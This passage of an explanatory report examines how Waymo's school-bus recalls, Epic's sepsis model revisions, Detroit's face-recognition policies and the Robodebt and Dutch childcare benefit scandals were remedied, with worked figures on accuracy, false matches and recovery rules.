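Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, kept its service running, so there is a longer record of how its remedy performed. US drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has its stop arm out, but in the autumn of 2025 Waymo's robotaxis would stop and then drive on while children could still be crossing.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces the fault to an earlier software update. Waymo had long programmed its cars not to block buses. A release that reached most of the fleet in mid-September changed how the cars predicted other road users' behavior, and the software began to classify some cars as blocking the bus. The company's internal safety process then worked largely as it should. Field monitoring recorded the first known case on September 22, engineers found the cause in October, and a safety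 committee ordered an urgent fix on October 30. All 3,067 affected systems had it by November 17. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions related to the fault.

The violations continued. The Austin, Texas, school district told CBS News that Waymo had received its 20th citation of the school year there by December 1 (*U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*, 2025). That is more than the 12 Waymo linked to the fault across all its cities, so some cars had probably passed buses for other reasons.

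According to NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a bus on January 12, 2026, and prompted a remote assistant in Michigan to confirm whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five cars with human drivers also passed the bus. Waymo could say that this was not a recurrence, since the software fault it had repaired played no known part, but the children on the bus faced the same danger. Human oversight also failed, which better training for remote assistants might prevent. A firmer remedy would be a software rule that keeps the car stopped while it detects a stop arm, whatever the assistant answers.

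In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents the agency identified happened after Waymo had finished the update. This does not by itself show that the fix failed, because the periods before and after the update differ greatly in length. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks before the update was complete, and roughly 35 school weeks passed between then and the query. If 60% of the incidents came after the update and were spread over all 35 weeks, the weekly number fell by about 60%. If NHTSA stopped counting in January, the weekly number rose. The agency has not published the total, and growth in Waymo's service would also change the result. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After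 the* (2026) reports Waymo's statement that it has had no citations since March, which is encouraging, although a violation leads to a citation only if someone notices it and acts on it.

Waymo could have removed most of the danger in November 2025 without new software by suspending service in Austin while children were getting on and off school buses. The city's school district had asked it to do this, and Topka (2025) asked in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, an email from NHTSA, whether it would. Waymo refused because it believed its software fixes were sufficient, Axios reported in *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The company would have lost a few hours of business on school days, and it could have resumed service at those times once tests showed that its cars stayed stopped for school buses.

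In another recall, Waymo limited freeway driving while engineers worked on a fix, according to NHTSA. The company had found in 2026 that its cars could enter closed construction zones on freeways and continue at speed. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) describes two recalls reported on November 30, one of which also concerned lane closures. The two recalls covered all 4,488 of Waymo's driverless cars, some of which had entered closed freeway lanes or failed to stay stopped when police signaled by hand.

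## Retraining and hospital governance after the Epic sepsis model

Waymo updated its whole fleet within three weeks of ordering a fix. Updates to hospital software often spread more slowly, because each hospital decides which version of a model to run and who receives its alerts. One of the best-studied examples is a model from Epic Systems, the leading supplier of electronic health records to US hospitals. It predicts sepsis, which doctors need to treat early. Epic has since replaced the model with a new version. Separately, a hospital in Cleveland, Ohio, ran a randomized trial of the original version in which pharmacists also received the alerts.

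### How an alert reaches staff

Epic released version 1 of its sepsis model in 2018. Every 15 minutes, the software gives each patient a score from 0 to 100, using items in the patient's record such as age, vital signs, laboratory results and diagnoses. Version 1 multiplies each item by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Epic worked out the weights from about 400,000 patient visits at three health systems between 2013 and 2015.

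The software raises an alert when a patient's score passes a threshold. The hospital chooses the threshold, who gets the alert and what form it takes, such as a message to a nurse or a flag on the emergency department's patient list. Staff then have to examine the patient and, if sepsis seems likely, order tests and antibiotics. An alert helps only if staff respond to it, and it helps most if it arrives before they suspect sepsis.

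### The Michigan validation

In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of version 1 on 38,455 hospitalizations at the university's health system. The table scales their results to 1,000 hospitalizations.

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 22 | 44 | 66 |
| No sepsis | 159 | 775 | 934 |
| Total | 181 | 819 | 1,000 |

Four measures follow from these numbers:

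- Sensitivity is the share of patients with sepsis whom the model flags: 22 of 66, or 33%.
- Specificity is the share of patients without sepsis for whom it raises no alert: 775 of 934, or 83%.
- Positive predictive value is the share of alerts that are correct: 22 of 181, or 12%. Staff would have to evaluate about eight patients to find one with sepsis, according to University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.
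- Alert load is the number of alerts staff have to deal with. Here the model flagged 18% of all hospitalized patients.

A fifth measure, discrimination, does not depend on the threshold. Researchers usually report it as the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Suppose two patients with sepsis score 8 and 4, and three without it score 5, 3 and 2. The patient with sepsis scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. Random scores would give 0.5 on average. Version 1 had an AUROC of 0.63 at Michigan, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83.

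A missed case does less damage if staff recognize the sepsis themselves. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that the model missed 1,709 patients, 60% of whom still received antibiotics in time. The other 680 or so had neither an alert nor timely treatment. The model flagged another 183 patients who did not get timely antibiotics. An earlier warning might therefore have helped roughly 870 patients in total, and the model identified about one in five of them. The study did not establish how many patients came to harm because their doctors relied on the model.

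Epic disputed the conclusions. A spokesperson said that Michigan had used a low threshold, which would produce more false alarms, and cited a study of 11,500 patients in South Carolina that associated the model with a 4% reduction in sepsis deaths. Epic was right that a higher threshold would have reduced false alarms, but the model would also have missed even more cases, and its AUROC would not have changed.

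Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, traced the gap between the two sets of figures to Epic's definition of sepsis. Epic had counted patients as having sepsis if the hospital billed for it, and had dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict sepsis that clinicians had recognized, at the time they recognized it. It also used antibiotics as an input. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors'* (2024) describes a later evaluation on 77,000 patients, in which the model appeared accurate when researchers included predictions it made after patients had received tests or treatment for sepsis, by which point an alert adds little to what staff already know.

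Michigan's result was not unusual. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined three studies of version 1 of the model and found an average AUROC of 0.65. In one of those studies, AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72 across nine hospitals. The model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

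### What Epic changed in version 2

Epic released a new version in 2022 that changed the algorithm, the definition of sepsis and the training data.

| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | Penalized logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs | Gradient-boosted trees: many small decision trees, each of which corrects errors left by the earlier ones |
| Definition of sepsis | Billing codes, with onset when a clinician intervened | Sepsis-3, a clinical definition that requires a suspected infection and worsening organ function |
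| Training data | Three health systems | Three health systems at first, then each customer's own records |

Decision trees can take combinations into account, such as by treating a fast heartbeat as more worrying in a patient with a fever than in one without. The new definition also removes the dependence on billing practices, but not on clinicians' decisions. Under Sepsis-3, researchers identify a suspected infection by whether staff took a culture and gave antibiotics, so patients whose sepsis nobody treated still do not count.

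Training the model locally requires work from the hospital. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) describes how Mass General Brigham, a group with nine hospitals in the study, did this. Epic chose the algorithm, its inputs and its settings. The hospital group matched each input to its own records and trained the model on about 250,000 visits. It then ran the model for over five months without showing the scores to staff. This fix therefore depends on an organization having the data and specialists to carry it out.

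### How much the new version improved

*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested both versions on 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems. Version 2 triggered the alerts that staff saw, while version 1 calculated its scores in the background. The comparison therefore used the same patients and the same definition of sepsis for both versions, which makes it much better than a comparison between different years or hospitals.

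Version 2 did better at every site. Its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for version 1. With thresholds set so that each version flagged 60% of sepsis cases, positive predictive value was 7% to 14% for version 1 and 13% to 26% for version 2. Staff would have had 6 to 13 false alarms for each correct alert with version 1, and 3 to 7 with version 2.

| Version 2 | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
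|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold needed for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Positive predictive value at that threshold | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Alerts per case of sepsis in the next 12 hours | 35 | 26 | 22 | 21 |
| Sepsis cases excluded for lack of an early blood count | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

Most alerts are still false because sepsis is uncommon. The relationship is:

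positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) / [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

At MetroHealth in Cleveland, 1.8% of the patients in the analysis had sepsis. At that rate, 18 of every 1,000 patients would have sepsis, and the model would flag 11 of them. Its specificity was 96%, so it would also flag about 39 of the 982 patients without sepsis, and only about one alert in five would be correct.

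The thresholds also show why hospitals need to test the model themselves. Michigan needs a threshold of 14 to catch 60% of its cases, so it would catch fewer if it copied Emory's threshold of 37.

Version 2 cannot make reliable predictions in a patient's first hour without a blood count, so Wong and colleagues' study excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour before a count was available. At Michigan these were 30% of sepsis cases, so catching 60% of the remaining cases means catching about 42% of all cases. Staff also saw version 2's alerts and may have ordered more cultures and antibiotics in response, which could have made some of its predictions appear correct. This effect was probably small, because the rate of sepsis did not change noticeably after the switch.

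Version 2 may have had an advantage because Wong and colleagues tested it on the same definition of sepsis it was trained on. Dutta and colleagues provide some reassurance. They tested it on 198,494 encounters using three definitions of sepsis, and the AUROC ranged from 0.85 to 0.94. But at a threshold that caught 82% of Sepsis-3 cases, only 11% of alerts were correct. The patients' doctors never saw the scores, so the alerts could not have influenced the results.

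Every site in the study by Wong and colleagues had trained version 2 on its own patients, so the results don't show how much of the improvement came from local training rather than the new algorithm or definition. The study also did not measure whether patients fared better. In August 2025, nearly three years after the release of version 2, 95 organizations used it and more than 100 still ran version 1.

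### The MetroHealth trial

In 2019, before Michigan published its findings, MetroHealth tested what staff could achieve with version 1. It tried the sort of measures a hospital might take after learning that a model was unreliable.

*Early Warning System for Timely Antibiotic Administration* (Tarabichi, 2021) describes how a hospital spent more than a year preparing to use the model. A committee of emergency doctors, infection specialists, pharmacists and data specialists first ran it silently for nine months. In the emergency department, the alert came before antibiotics in 54% of cases, so it might speed up treatment. The hospital then standardized its response to sepsis, gave pharmacists a role in it, and trained staff. The alert appeared as a simple flag, without a score, on the screen staff already used to track patients.

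*Improving Timeliness of Antibiotic Administration Using a Provider and Pharmacist Facing Sepsis* (Tarabichi, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) reports results for 598 patients. The trial assigned patients to two groups by the last digit of an internal identification number. In one group, doctors and nurses saw the alert and a pharmacist was notified. In the other, the software recorded the alert but did not display it.

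| | Alert shown (285 patients) | Alert hidden (313 patients) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median time from arrival to antibiotics | 2.3 hours | 3.0 hours | 0.039 |
| Median days alive and out of hospital, of 28 | 24.1 | 22.5 | 0.011 |
| Deaths within 28 days | 6.0% | 9.9% | 0.077 |

About the same share of patients received antibiotics in both groups, so the alerts did not noticeably increase treatment of people who may not have needed it. Case Western Reserve University's *Early-warning system for sepsis shown to improve survival rates and cut hospital* (2021) credits the system with better survival, but the difference in deaths was not statistically significant. The trial would have needed about 750 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in deaths from 9.9% to 6.0%.

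The pharmacists may have contributed a good deal, since the median time between ordering antibiotics and giving them fell from 0.7 to 0.4 hours, and pharmacists can help directly at this stage. Tarabichi said in Contagion's *Prospective Real-World Study Finds Epic Sepsis Model Speeds Antibiotics* that pharmacists appreciated the system most and felt more connected to decisions about patients. However, the trial had no group in which only doctors and nurses saw the alert, so it cannot separate the pharmacists' effect from that of the flag. It also did not measure the effect of the new procedures and training, which applied to both groups.

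The MetroHealth trial does not contradict the Michigan study, because it tested whether staff in one emergency department worked faster with the model's help, while the Michigan study measured how well the model identified sepsis across a whole hospital. A model that misses many cases can still help some of the patients it flags, as long as staff keep looking for sepsis in the others.

### COMPOSER and other deployed systems

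The University of California San Diego deployed its own sepsis model, COMPOSER, which alerts nurses in two emergency departments. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care and survival* (Boussina et al., 2024) studied 6,217 patients with sepsis. It used data from the 705 days before the launch to estimate the in-hospital death rate without the alerts, and compared this with the actual rate over the following 145 days. The actual rate was 1.9 percentage points lower than expected (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 3.5), a relative fall of 17%.

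This study's design is weaker than MetroHealth's because no patients went without the alerts during the same months. Tarabichi points out that recorded sepsis mortality tends to fall over time anyway, possibly because hospitals diagnose more cases. Suppose 110 of 1,000 patients with sepsis die, a rate of 11%. If an alert leads doctors to diagnose another 200 mild cases, of whom four die, the rate falls to 9.5% without anyone being saved. Boussina and colleagues adjusted for differences between patients, but that cannot entirely rule out this effect. The hospital also introduced the model and the nurses' alert together, so the result does not show which mattered more.

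*Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* (Taj, Osman and colleagues, 2026) reviewed nine studies of AI systems that clinicians used with real patients. Four reported fewer deaths, but three of those were not randomized. One of the four followed 19 US hospitals as they introduced a system that predicts when patients will deteriorate. Nurses at a remote center reviewed its scores. After an alert, patients were 16% less likely to die within 30 days than similar patients at hospitals that did not yet have the system. This is stronger evidence than a before-and-after comparison because the hospitals introduced the system at different times.

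Taj and colleagues conclude that the benefit seems to depend as much on who receives an alert and how they respond as on the model's discrimination. That fits the MetroHealth result. But the studies differed so much in their models, patients and outcomes that the researchers did not combine their results, and comparing such studies provides only weak evidence about the value of any particular way of handling alerts.

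### How many hospitals test their models

A hospital can respond to a weak model only if it knows the model is weak. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah et al., 2025) reports national survey results on whether hospitals that use predictive models had evaluated those models on their own data.

| Share that evaluated all or most of their models | 2023 | 2024 |
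|---|---|---|
| For accuracy | 63% | 71% |
| For bias | 44% | 57% |
| After introducing them | Not asked | 58% |
| For accuracy: hospitals in a larger system | 66% | 76% |
| For accuracy: independent hospitals | 44% | 41% |

The share of hospitals that had tested at least some of their models for accuracy rose only slightly, from 80% to 82%. Most of the progress came from hospitals that already tested some models and began testing more. Independent hospitals made no progress, perhaps because they have fewer specialists to do the testing. In 2024, 15% of respondents did not know whether their hospital had tested its models for accuracy.

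The surveys rely on hospitals' own answers, and only about half of hospitals responded in 2024. They also do not show whether hospitals acted on their test results. Michigan had unusually good evidence about version 1 from 2021, yet Wong and colleagues report that it was using that version for live alerts immediately before it switched to version 2 in November 2024. A hospital may have good reasons to keep an imperfect model.

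Newer survey data cover adoption, not testing. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, found that 77% of hospitals used generative AI in 2025, more than twice the share in 2024, so hospitals have many more systems to check. In June 2026 the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, launched a certification for responsible use of AI that includes governance standards, according to HIT Consultant (2026). It is too recent to know whether certified hospitals have better results.

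### The comparison nobody has made

Retraining reduced the model's errors, but no evidence yet shows whether version 2 leads to fewer deaths than version 1. MetroHealth has evidence of benefit to patients, but only for an alert combined with a pharmacist. No published study appears to have compared improving the model with improving the response to its alerts.

A trial could do this by dividing patients into four groups. Version 1 would generate alerts for half the patients and version 2 for the other half. Within each half, the alerts would go either to doctors and nurses alone or to a pharmacist as well. The software can already do most of this, since MetroHealth showed or hid alerts for individual patients and the four health systems ran both versions at once.

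The main obstacle to comparing two kinds of alert is the number of patients needed, because their effects will probably differ less than those of an alert and no alert. Detecting a fall in mortality from 8% to 6% would take about 5,100 patients in total. MetroHealth recruited about 150 a month, so it would need nearly three years, while a dozen similar hospitals could finish in about three months.

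## Face recognition accuracy and police procedure after wrongful arrests

A false match from face recognition software can put an innocent person in jail. In January 2020, police in Detroit, Michigan, made the first publicly reported wrongful arrest based on such a match. Developers have since made the software more accurate, and Detroit has tightened its police procedures.

### From a video still to an arrest warrant

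The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) represented the arrested man, Robert Williams. The ACLU's *Williams v. City of Detroit* describes how police came to suspect him of stealing watches from a Detroit store in 2018:

1. Probe image: Detroit police took a blurry still from the store's security video. The image police search with is called the probe.
2. Candidates: the Michigan State Police ran the search. The software scores how closely the probe resembles each stored photo and ranks the results, and an examiner reviews the top candidates. One possible match was Williams's expired driver's license photo.
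3. Lineup: Detroit police showed six photos, including Williams's, to a security contractor for the store. The contractor had not seen the theft, only the video, and picked Williams.
4. Warrant: a detective applied for an arrest warrant. According to the ACLU, the application left out facts that would have told the magistrate how unreliable the match and the lineup were.

Police held Williams for 30 hours, although he had been nowhere near the store.

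The lineup identification was not independent evidence for the match. The software selects people who look like the person in the probe image, so an innocent person it selects will probably resemble the culprit much more than the other people in the lineup do. A letter from the ACLU of Maryland to the state police makes this argument and lists six wrongful arrests, including Williams's, in which police obtained a warrant using only a false match and a person's mistaken identification.

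Suppose police hold 100 lineups, 50 with the culprit and 50 with an innocent suspect. Witnesses pick the culprit in 40 of the first 50. If they pick the innocent suspect in 10% of the other 50, 5 of their 45 identifications are wrong, or 11%. If the innocent suspects are lookalikes and witnesses pick them 60% of the time, 30 of 70 identifications are wrong, or 43%.

### Accuracy in government tests

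The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests face recognition on databases of up to 12 million people. In 2018, NIST found that the best algorithms missed fewer than 0.2% of people when the photos were good, and that at least 28 developers had algorithms more accurate than the best one from 2013. By 2019, the miss rate was approaching 0.1%. In 2024, an algorithm from the Japanese company NEC had a miss rate of 0.15% when set to allow a false match in one of every 1,000 searches for people not in the database, according to ID Tech's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024).

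The latest results are from August 2026. The French supplier IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced that it ranked first in all of NIST's mugshot searches and had cut its errors in a test using visa and border photos by more than 40% since its 2025 entry. It did not give the error rates themselves.

Police searches are often harder than these tests. In the presentation *Face Recognition*, NIST scientist Grother (2026) concludes that a leading algorithm will always find the right person if that person is in the database, the stored photo isn't too old, and the probe image is reasonably clear and unmanipulated. Twins and some other cases remain difficult. Security cameras often produce small, dark or angled images, which can make an algorithm miss the right person or match the wrong one. Grother shows that very low resolution can give two different people a high similarity score, and that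 false matches become more common as a face turns away from the camera.

Error rates also differ between groups. In one of Grother's examples, searches at the same threshold produced a false match for about one in 16 East Asian women, compared with one in 1,300 Eastern European men. Biometric Update's *Tighter policies lead to fewer facial recognition searches for Detroit police* reports that most algorithms NIST has tested are more likely to misidentify women, older people and people with darker skin, but that the differences are very small for the most accurate algorithms. A department can therefore reduce these differences by choosing more accurate software.

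All three people known to have been wrongly arrested in Detroit after a false match are Black. Police searched almost entirely for Black suspects, who were the subject of 111 of 115 requests in 2020, so most of those wrongly arrested would have been Black even if the software were equally accurate for everyone. The arrests alone therefore do not show how biased the software was.

### When the culprit is not in the database

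NIST's miss rates apply to people who are in the database. If the culprit is not in it, every candidate the software returns is wrong. Police often set the software to return a fixed number of candidates, no matter how low their scores are. With that setting, as Grother points out, the false alarm rate for someone who is not in the database is 100%, and only the human reviewer can prevent a false lead.

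Police can instead ask for only those candidates who score above a threshold. If each comparison with a stranger has a probability f of passing the threshold, and comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one false match among N photos is:

chance of a false match = 1 − (1 − f)ᴺ

| Photos in the database | f = 1 in 10 million | f = 1 in 20 million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 10% | 5% |
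| 12 million | 70% | 45% |
| 45 million | 99% | 89% |

The last row matches the collection available to the Michigan State Police, which Georgetown researchers cited by WCMU (2020) put at about 45 million images. If a developer halves the false match rate while the database grows from 12 million photos to 45 million, the chance of a false match still rises from 70% to 89%. Police can raise the threshold to compensate, but will then miss more culprits. A larger database is more likely to include the culprit, but if it doesn't, the top candidate will probably look more like the culprit than one from a smaller database would.

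### Detroit's first policy and the Woodruff arrest

Detroit bought its software in 2017 and used it for nearly two years without a specific policy. The first policy took effect on September 19, 2019, after the search that led to Williams but four months before his arrest. According to the local news site BridgeDetroit, its main rules limited searches to suspects in violent crimes and home invasions, and required an analyst to verify each match and a supervisor to approve it. The rules also treated a match as only a lead, which could never be the sole basis for an arrest. *Detroit Police Department's Use of Facial Recognition Dramatically Down* (Lengel, 2026) quotes a police statement that refers to three independent sign-offs.

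On February 16, 2023, Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking she had not committed. They had run video from a gas station through face recognition software and put an old photo of her in a lineup, and the victim had picked her. She spent about ten hours in jail, and prosecutors dropped the case in March. The police had repeated the mistake they made in Williams's case, despite the new policy.

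A weakness of the sign-offs was that reviewers had to judge whether two photos showed the same stranger, a task at which Grother considers software far better than people. A reviewer may still notice a small feature that rules someone out, but otherwise the resemblance that misled the software is likely to mislead the reviewer too.

The rule that a match is only a lead failed because the lineup gave police a second piece of evidence, so they could follow the rule without investigating independently. Biometric Update's *Detroit police change facial recognition procedure as falsely accused woman sues* reports that police chief James White blamed the lineup and said the software had done what it was designed to do. The lead detective also knew that witnesses had not described the carjacker as pregnant, but did not go back to ask them about it.

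### The 2024 settlement

Detroit changed some procedures in August 2023. In June 2024 it settled Williams's lawsuit, paid him $300,000 and agreed to stricter rules, which a federal court can enforce for four years. The main rules address each step that had gone wrong.

| Step | Earlier problem | Rule under the settlement |
|---|---|---|
| Probe image | Police searched with a blurry still | Examiners must reject unsuitable images |
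| Candidates | Investigators could overlook signs that a match was weak | A report must describe the image's flaws and say how many other photos of the candidate are in the database |
| Lineup | A lookalike stood out, and in Williams's case the witness had seen only the video | A supervisor must first confirm that independent evidence links the suspect to the crime; the witness must have seen the culprit in person; the photo found by the software may not appear |
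| Warrant | A match and a lineup were enough | Police need further independent evidence and written approval from two commanding officers |

The number of other photos matters because a match to one old photo of a person, but not to five newer ones, is probably wrong. An officer who doesn't know who the suspect is must also show the photos one at a time, so that the witness is less likely to choose whoever looks most like the culprit.

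Most of these rules are administrative controls, but they are much stronger than the 2019 policy because a lineup no longer counts as the extra evidence needed for an arrest. A detective would need evidence that does not depend on resemblance, such as DNA or phone location data.

The settlement also required Detroit to review every case from February 2017 to August 2023 in which police made an arrest or obtained a warrant after a face recognition lead. Police had to notify the prosecutor if the arrest was supported only by a match, or only by a match and a lineup. The review could show how often the old procedures led to poorly supported arrests. The department told BridgeDetroit that it had finished the review but did not immediately provide a summary of the findings.

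### What the fall in searches shows

Detroit police now rarely use face recognition.

| Year | Searches | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 115 | Possible match in 60% |
| 2021 | 136 | Not reported |
| 2023 | 100 | Not reported |
| 2024 | 28 | Not reported |
| 2025 | 9 | One lead |
| 2026, to April 12 | 1 | One lead |

The Detroit Police Department's facial recognition searches fell 91% between 2023 and 2025. The department credits the stricter rules, although searches had already fallen by about a quarter between 2021 and 2023. Its *Weekly Report on Facial Recognition* (2025) records no searches that violated the policy that year, but the count is the department's own. BridgeDetroit tried to check how many searches the state police had run for Detroit, but narrowed its request after the state police asked for $1,000 to produce the records.

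No wrongful arrest is known to have resulted from a search in 2024 or 2025, but this is weak evidence that each search became safer. Woodruff's is the only known wrongful arrest from the 351 searches in 2020, 2021 and 2023. At that rate, the 37 searches in 2024 and 2025 would have had a 90% chance of producing no wrongful arrest. By the rule of three, Detroit would need about 1,050 searches without a wrongful arrest to bring the 95% upper bound on its wrongful arrest rate down to the old rate. At nine searches a year, that would take more than a century.

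The drop in searches should still reduce wrongful arrests by about 91%, even if each search is as risky as before. Detroit has not formally banned face recognition, but it has come close to eliminating its use, and elimination is the top level of the hierarchy of controls.

### The cost of lost leads

Police object that restrictions make crimes harder to solve. The Michigan State Police argue on their website that a ban on face recognition would force examiners to compare images by hand, making investigations slower and more expensive and putting the public at greater risk. Detroit's department also says the software is useful for identifying suspects.

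The restrictions could plausibly let more criminals go free, especially when police investigating a violent crime have a clear image and no other leads. If Detroit had run 100 searches in 2025 and 60% had produced a possible match, as in 2020, investigators would have had 60 leads instead of one. But nobody knows how many of those leads would have been correct, or how many cases police would have solved without them. The department told BridgeDetroit that it has no data on how often face recognition led to an arrest or conviction. Without such data, neither police nor critics can show whether the restrictions let more criminals go free.

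Detroit could record, for each face recognition search, whether other evidence later confirmed or ruled out the lead. The 2024 policy already requires an annual evaluation that includes the number of cases in which the software helped.

### Wrongful arrests outside Detroit

In 2024, the ACLU of Maryland knew of at least seven US wrongful arrests linked to face recognition. By 2026, the ACLU's national count was at least 14. Lawsuits often reveal an arrest years later, and there is no national count of searches, so the increase does not show that a search has become more likely to lead to a wrongful arrest.

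In one of the most recent cases, US Marshals in Tennessee arrested Angela Lipps at gunpoint in July 2025 while she was babysitting. Software had linked her to a bank crime that police in Fargo, North Dakota, were investigating. TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* (2026) reports that she is suing the city and a detective for $10 million. CaraComp's *Facial Recognition Technology* (2026), an article from a company that sells face comparison software, says she spent four months in jail, not six, and that records cleared her. Police deny wrongdoing.

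Other cases reported in 2026 involve earlier arrests. Police in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, arrested a man named Dillon in 2023 although he told them he had been more than 300 miles from the crime. They rejected his alibi because of a facial recognition match, according to CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* (2026). The outcome of a lawsuit against police in Reno, Nevada, depends on whether officers had adequate training, Burt (2026) reports in *Reno PD liability in facial recognition arrest lawsuit comes down to training*. It is less clear which written rules applied in Fargo, Jacksonville Beach and Reno, or whether officers followed them.

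Police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio for check fraud in 2024, and prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he had not been at the bank. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that, according to his complaint, the detective relied on a face recognition match alone even though department policy allowed officers to use matches only as leads. The detective denies wrongdoing. In November 2026 a federal judge let the case continue, ruling that the Constitution forbids arrests based only on "an uncorroborated conclusion by AI".

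Michigan Public's *Woman wrongly accused of carjacking loses lawsuit against Detroit police* (2025) reports that in August 2025 another federal judge called Woodruff's arrest troubling but dismissed her lawsuit, because her lawyer had not shown that the officer lacked probable cause. Her lawyer planned to appeal. The main difference from the earlier case is that a witness had picked Woodruff from a lineup. A department whose only rule is against arresting someone on a match alone could therefore repeat Detroit's mistake without breaking that rule, and its officers might not be liable. Maryland law requires independent evidence in addition to a match, and the ACLU of Maryland has urged the state police to specify that a lineup does not count as independent evidence.

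## Reform of government benefit systems after Robodebt and the Dutch childcare scandal

Australia's Robodebt program compared benefit claims with tax records and turned the results directly into debts, without the independent evidence that Detroit police now need before they act on a computer match. Robodebt ran on fixed rules, as MCAS did, and was not AI. The Dutch tax office used a self-learning model to choose which parents to check for errors in their childcare benefits, and ordered many of them to repay ruinous sums. Both governments apologized and promised reform, but each later admitted to unlawful decisions in another benefit system.

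### How Robodebt produced false debts

Australian law bases each income support payment on what a person earned in that fortnight, but the tax office's figures covered a whole year. Robodebt spread the annual total evenly across the fortnights and compared the result with the income the person had reported. Unless the person could explain the difference, the government demanded money back. An example with simplified benefit rules shows what could go wrong:

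1. A woman earns A$1,600 a fortnight for half the year (13 fortnights) and claims no benefits.
2. She loses her job and receives A$500 a fortnight in benefits for the other 13, correctly reporting that she has no income.
3. Her income for the year is A$20,800. Averaging turns this into A$800 for every fortnight.
4. Benefits fall by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100 a fortnight. With an income of A$800, she would have been entitled to only A$150.
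5. She therefore appears to have received A$350 too much in each of 13 fortnights, and gets a bill for A$4,550.

In fact she owes nothing. Averaging works only for people who earn about the same all year. According to Austaxpolicy, that excludes many students, because the academic year and the tax year do not coincide. The woman could have cleared herself with old payslips, but she had to find them, because the government relied on the people it accused to catch its errors.

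According to the Federal Court judgment *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026), between July 2015 and November 2019 the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, or roughly A$4,100 each. It collected about A$751 million.

More accurate software would not have helped, because the fault was in the rule of dividing annual income by 26 to estimate fortnightly income. The arithmetic was correct: A$20,800 divided by 26 is exactly A$800. But a lawyer quoted by LSJ, a legal magazine, explained that an annual figure cannot establish what a person earned in a particular fortnight. Staff who applied the rule by hand made the same mistake, as in an early, more manual stage of the program described by the news site BTW Media. A program that used payroll records for each fortnight could have calculated genuine debts, but the government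 would first have had to change what it accepted as proof.

Beach notes that the Australian government kept using income averaging despite legal advice that it was unlawful and numerous tribunal decisions rejecting it. The government stopped using averaging as the only basis for debts in November 2019, when it conceded a test case.

### The Dutch model and the recovery rules

The Dutch tax office's model scored childcare benefit applications by how likely they were to contain errors. It was trained on correct and incorrect applications and used a few dozen indicators, including second nationality, according to the privacy association IAPP. Civil servants then checked the applications it selected. *Ethnically diverse parents targeted far more often* (NL Times, 2022) reports that the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found that parents of foreign descent were up to twice as likely to face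 checks or enforcement as parents of Dutch descent.

The Dutch tax office should have deleted its records of dual nationality in 2014, but in May 2018 it still held them for 1.4 million people, according to NL Times' *Tax Authority discriminated against parents with dual nationality* (2020). The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that the tax office told the privacy regulator it had since removed nationality from the model and had deleted the dual-nationality data by mid-2020.

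Being selected did not by itself mean that a parent owed money. Much of the damage came from how the tax office applied the recovery law. Suppose a family had childcare costs of €12,000, received €10,000 in benefits, and had receipts for only €11,500. A proportionate rule would reclaim about €417, the share of the benefits that covered the missing €500. The tax office often reclaimed the full €10,000, 24 times as much.

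The all-or-nothing rule would cost 1,000 such families €10 million in total. A better model that selected half as many families would reduce this to €5 million. Proportionate recovery would reduce it to about €0.4 million without any change to the model, and would also protect families whom officials had selected in some other way.

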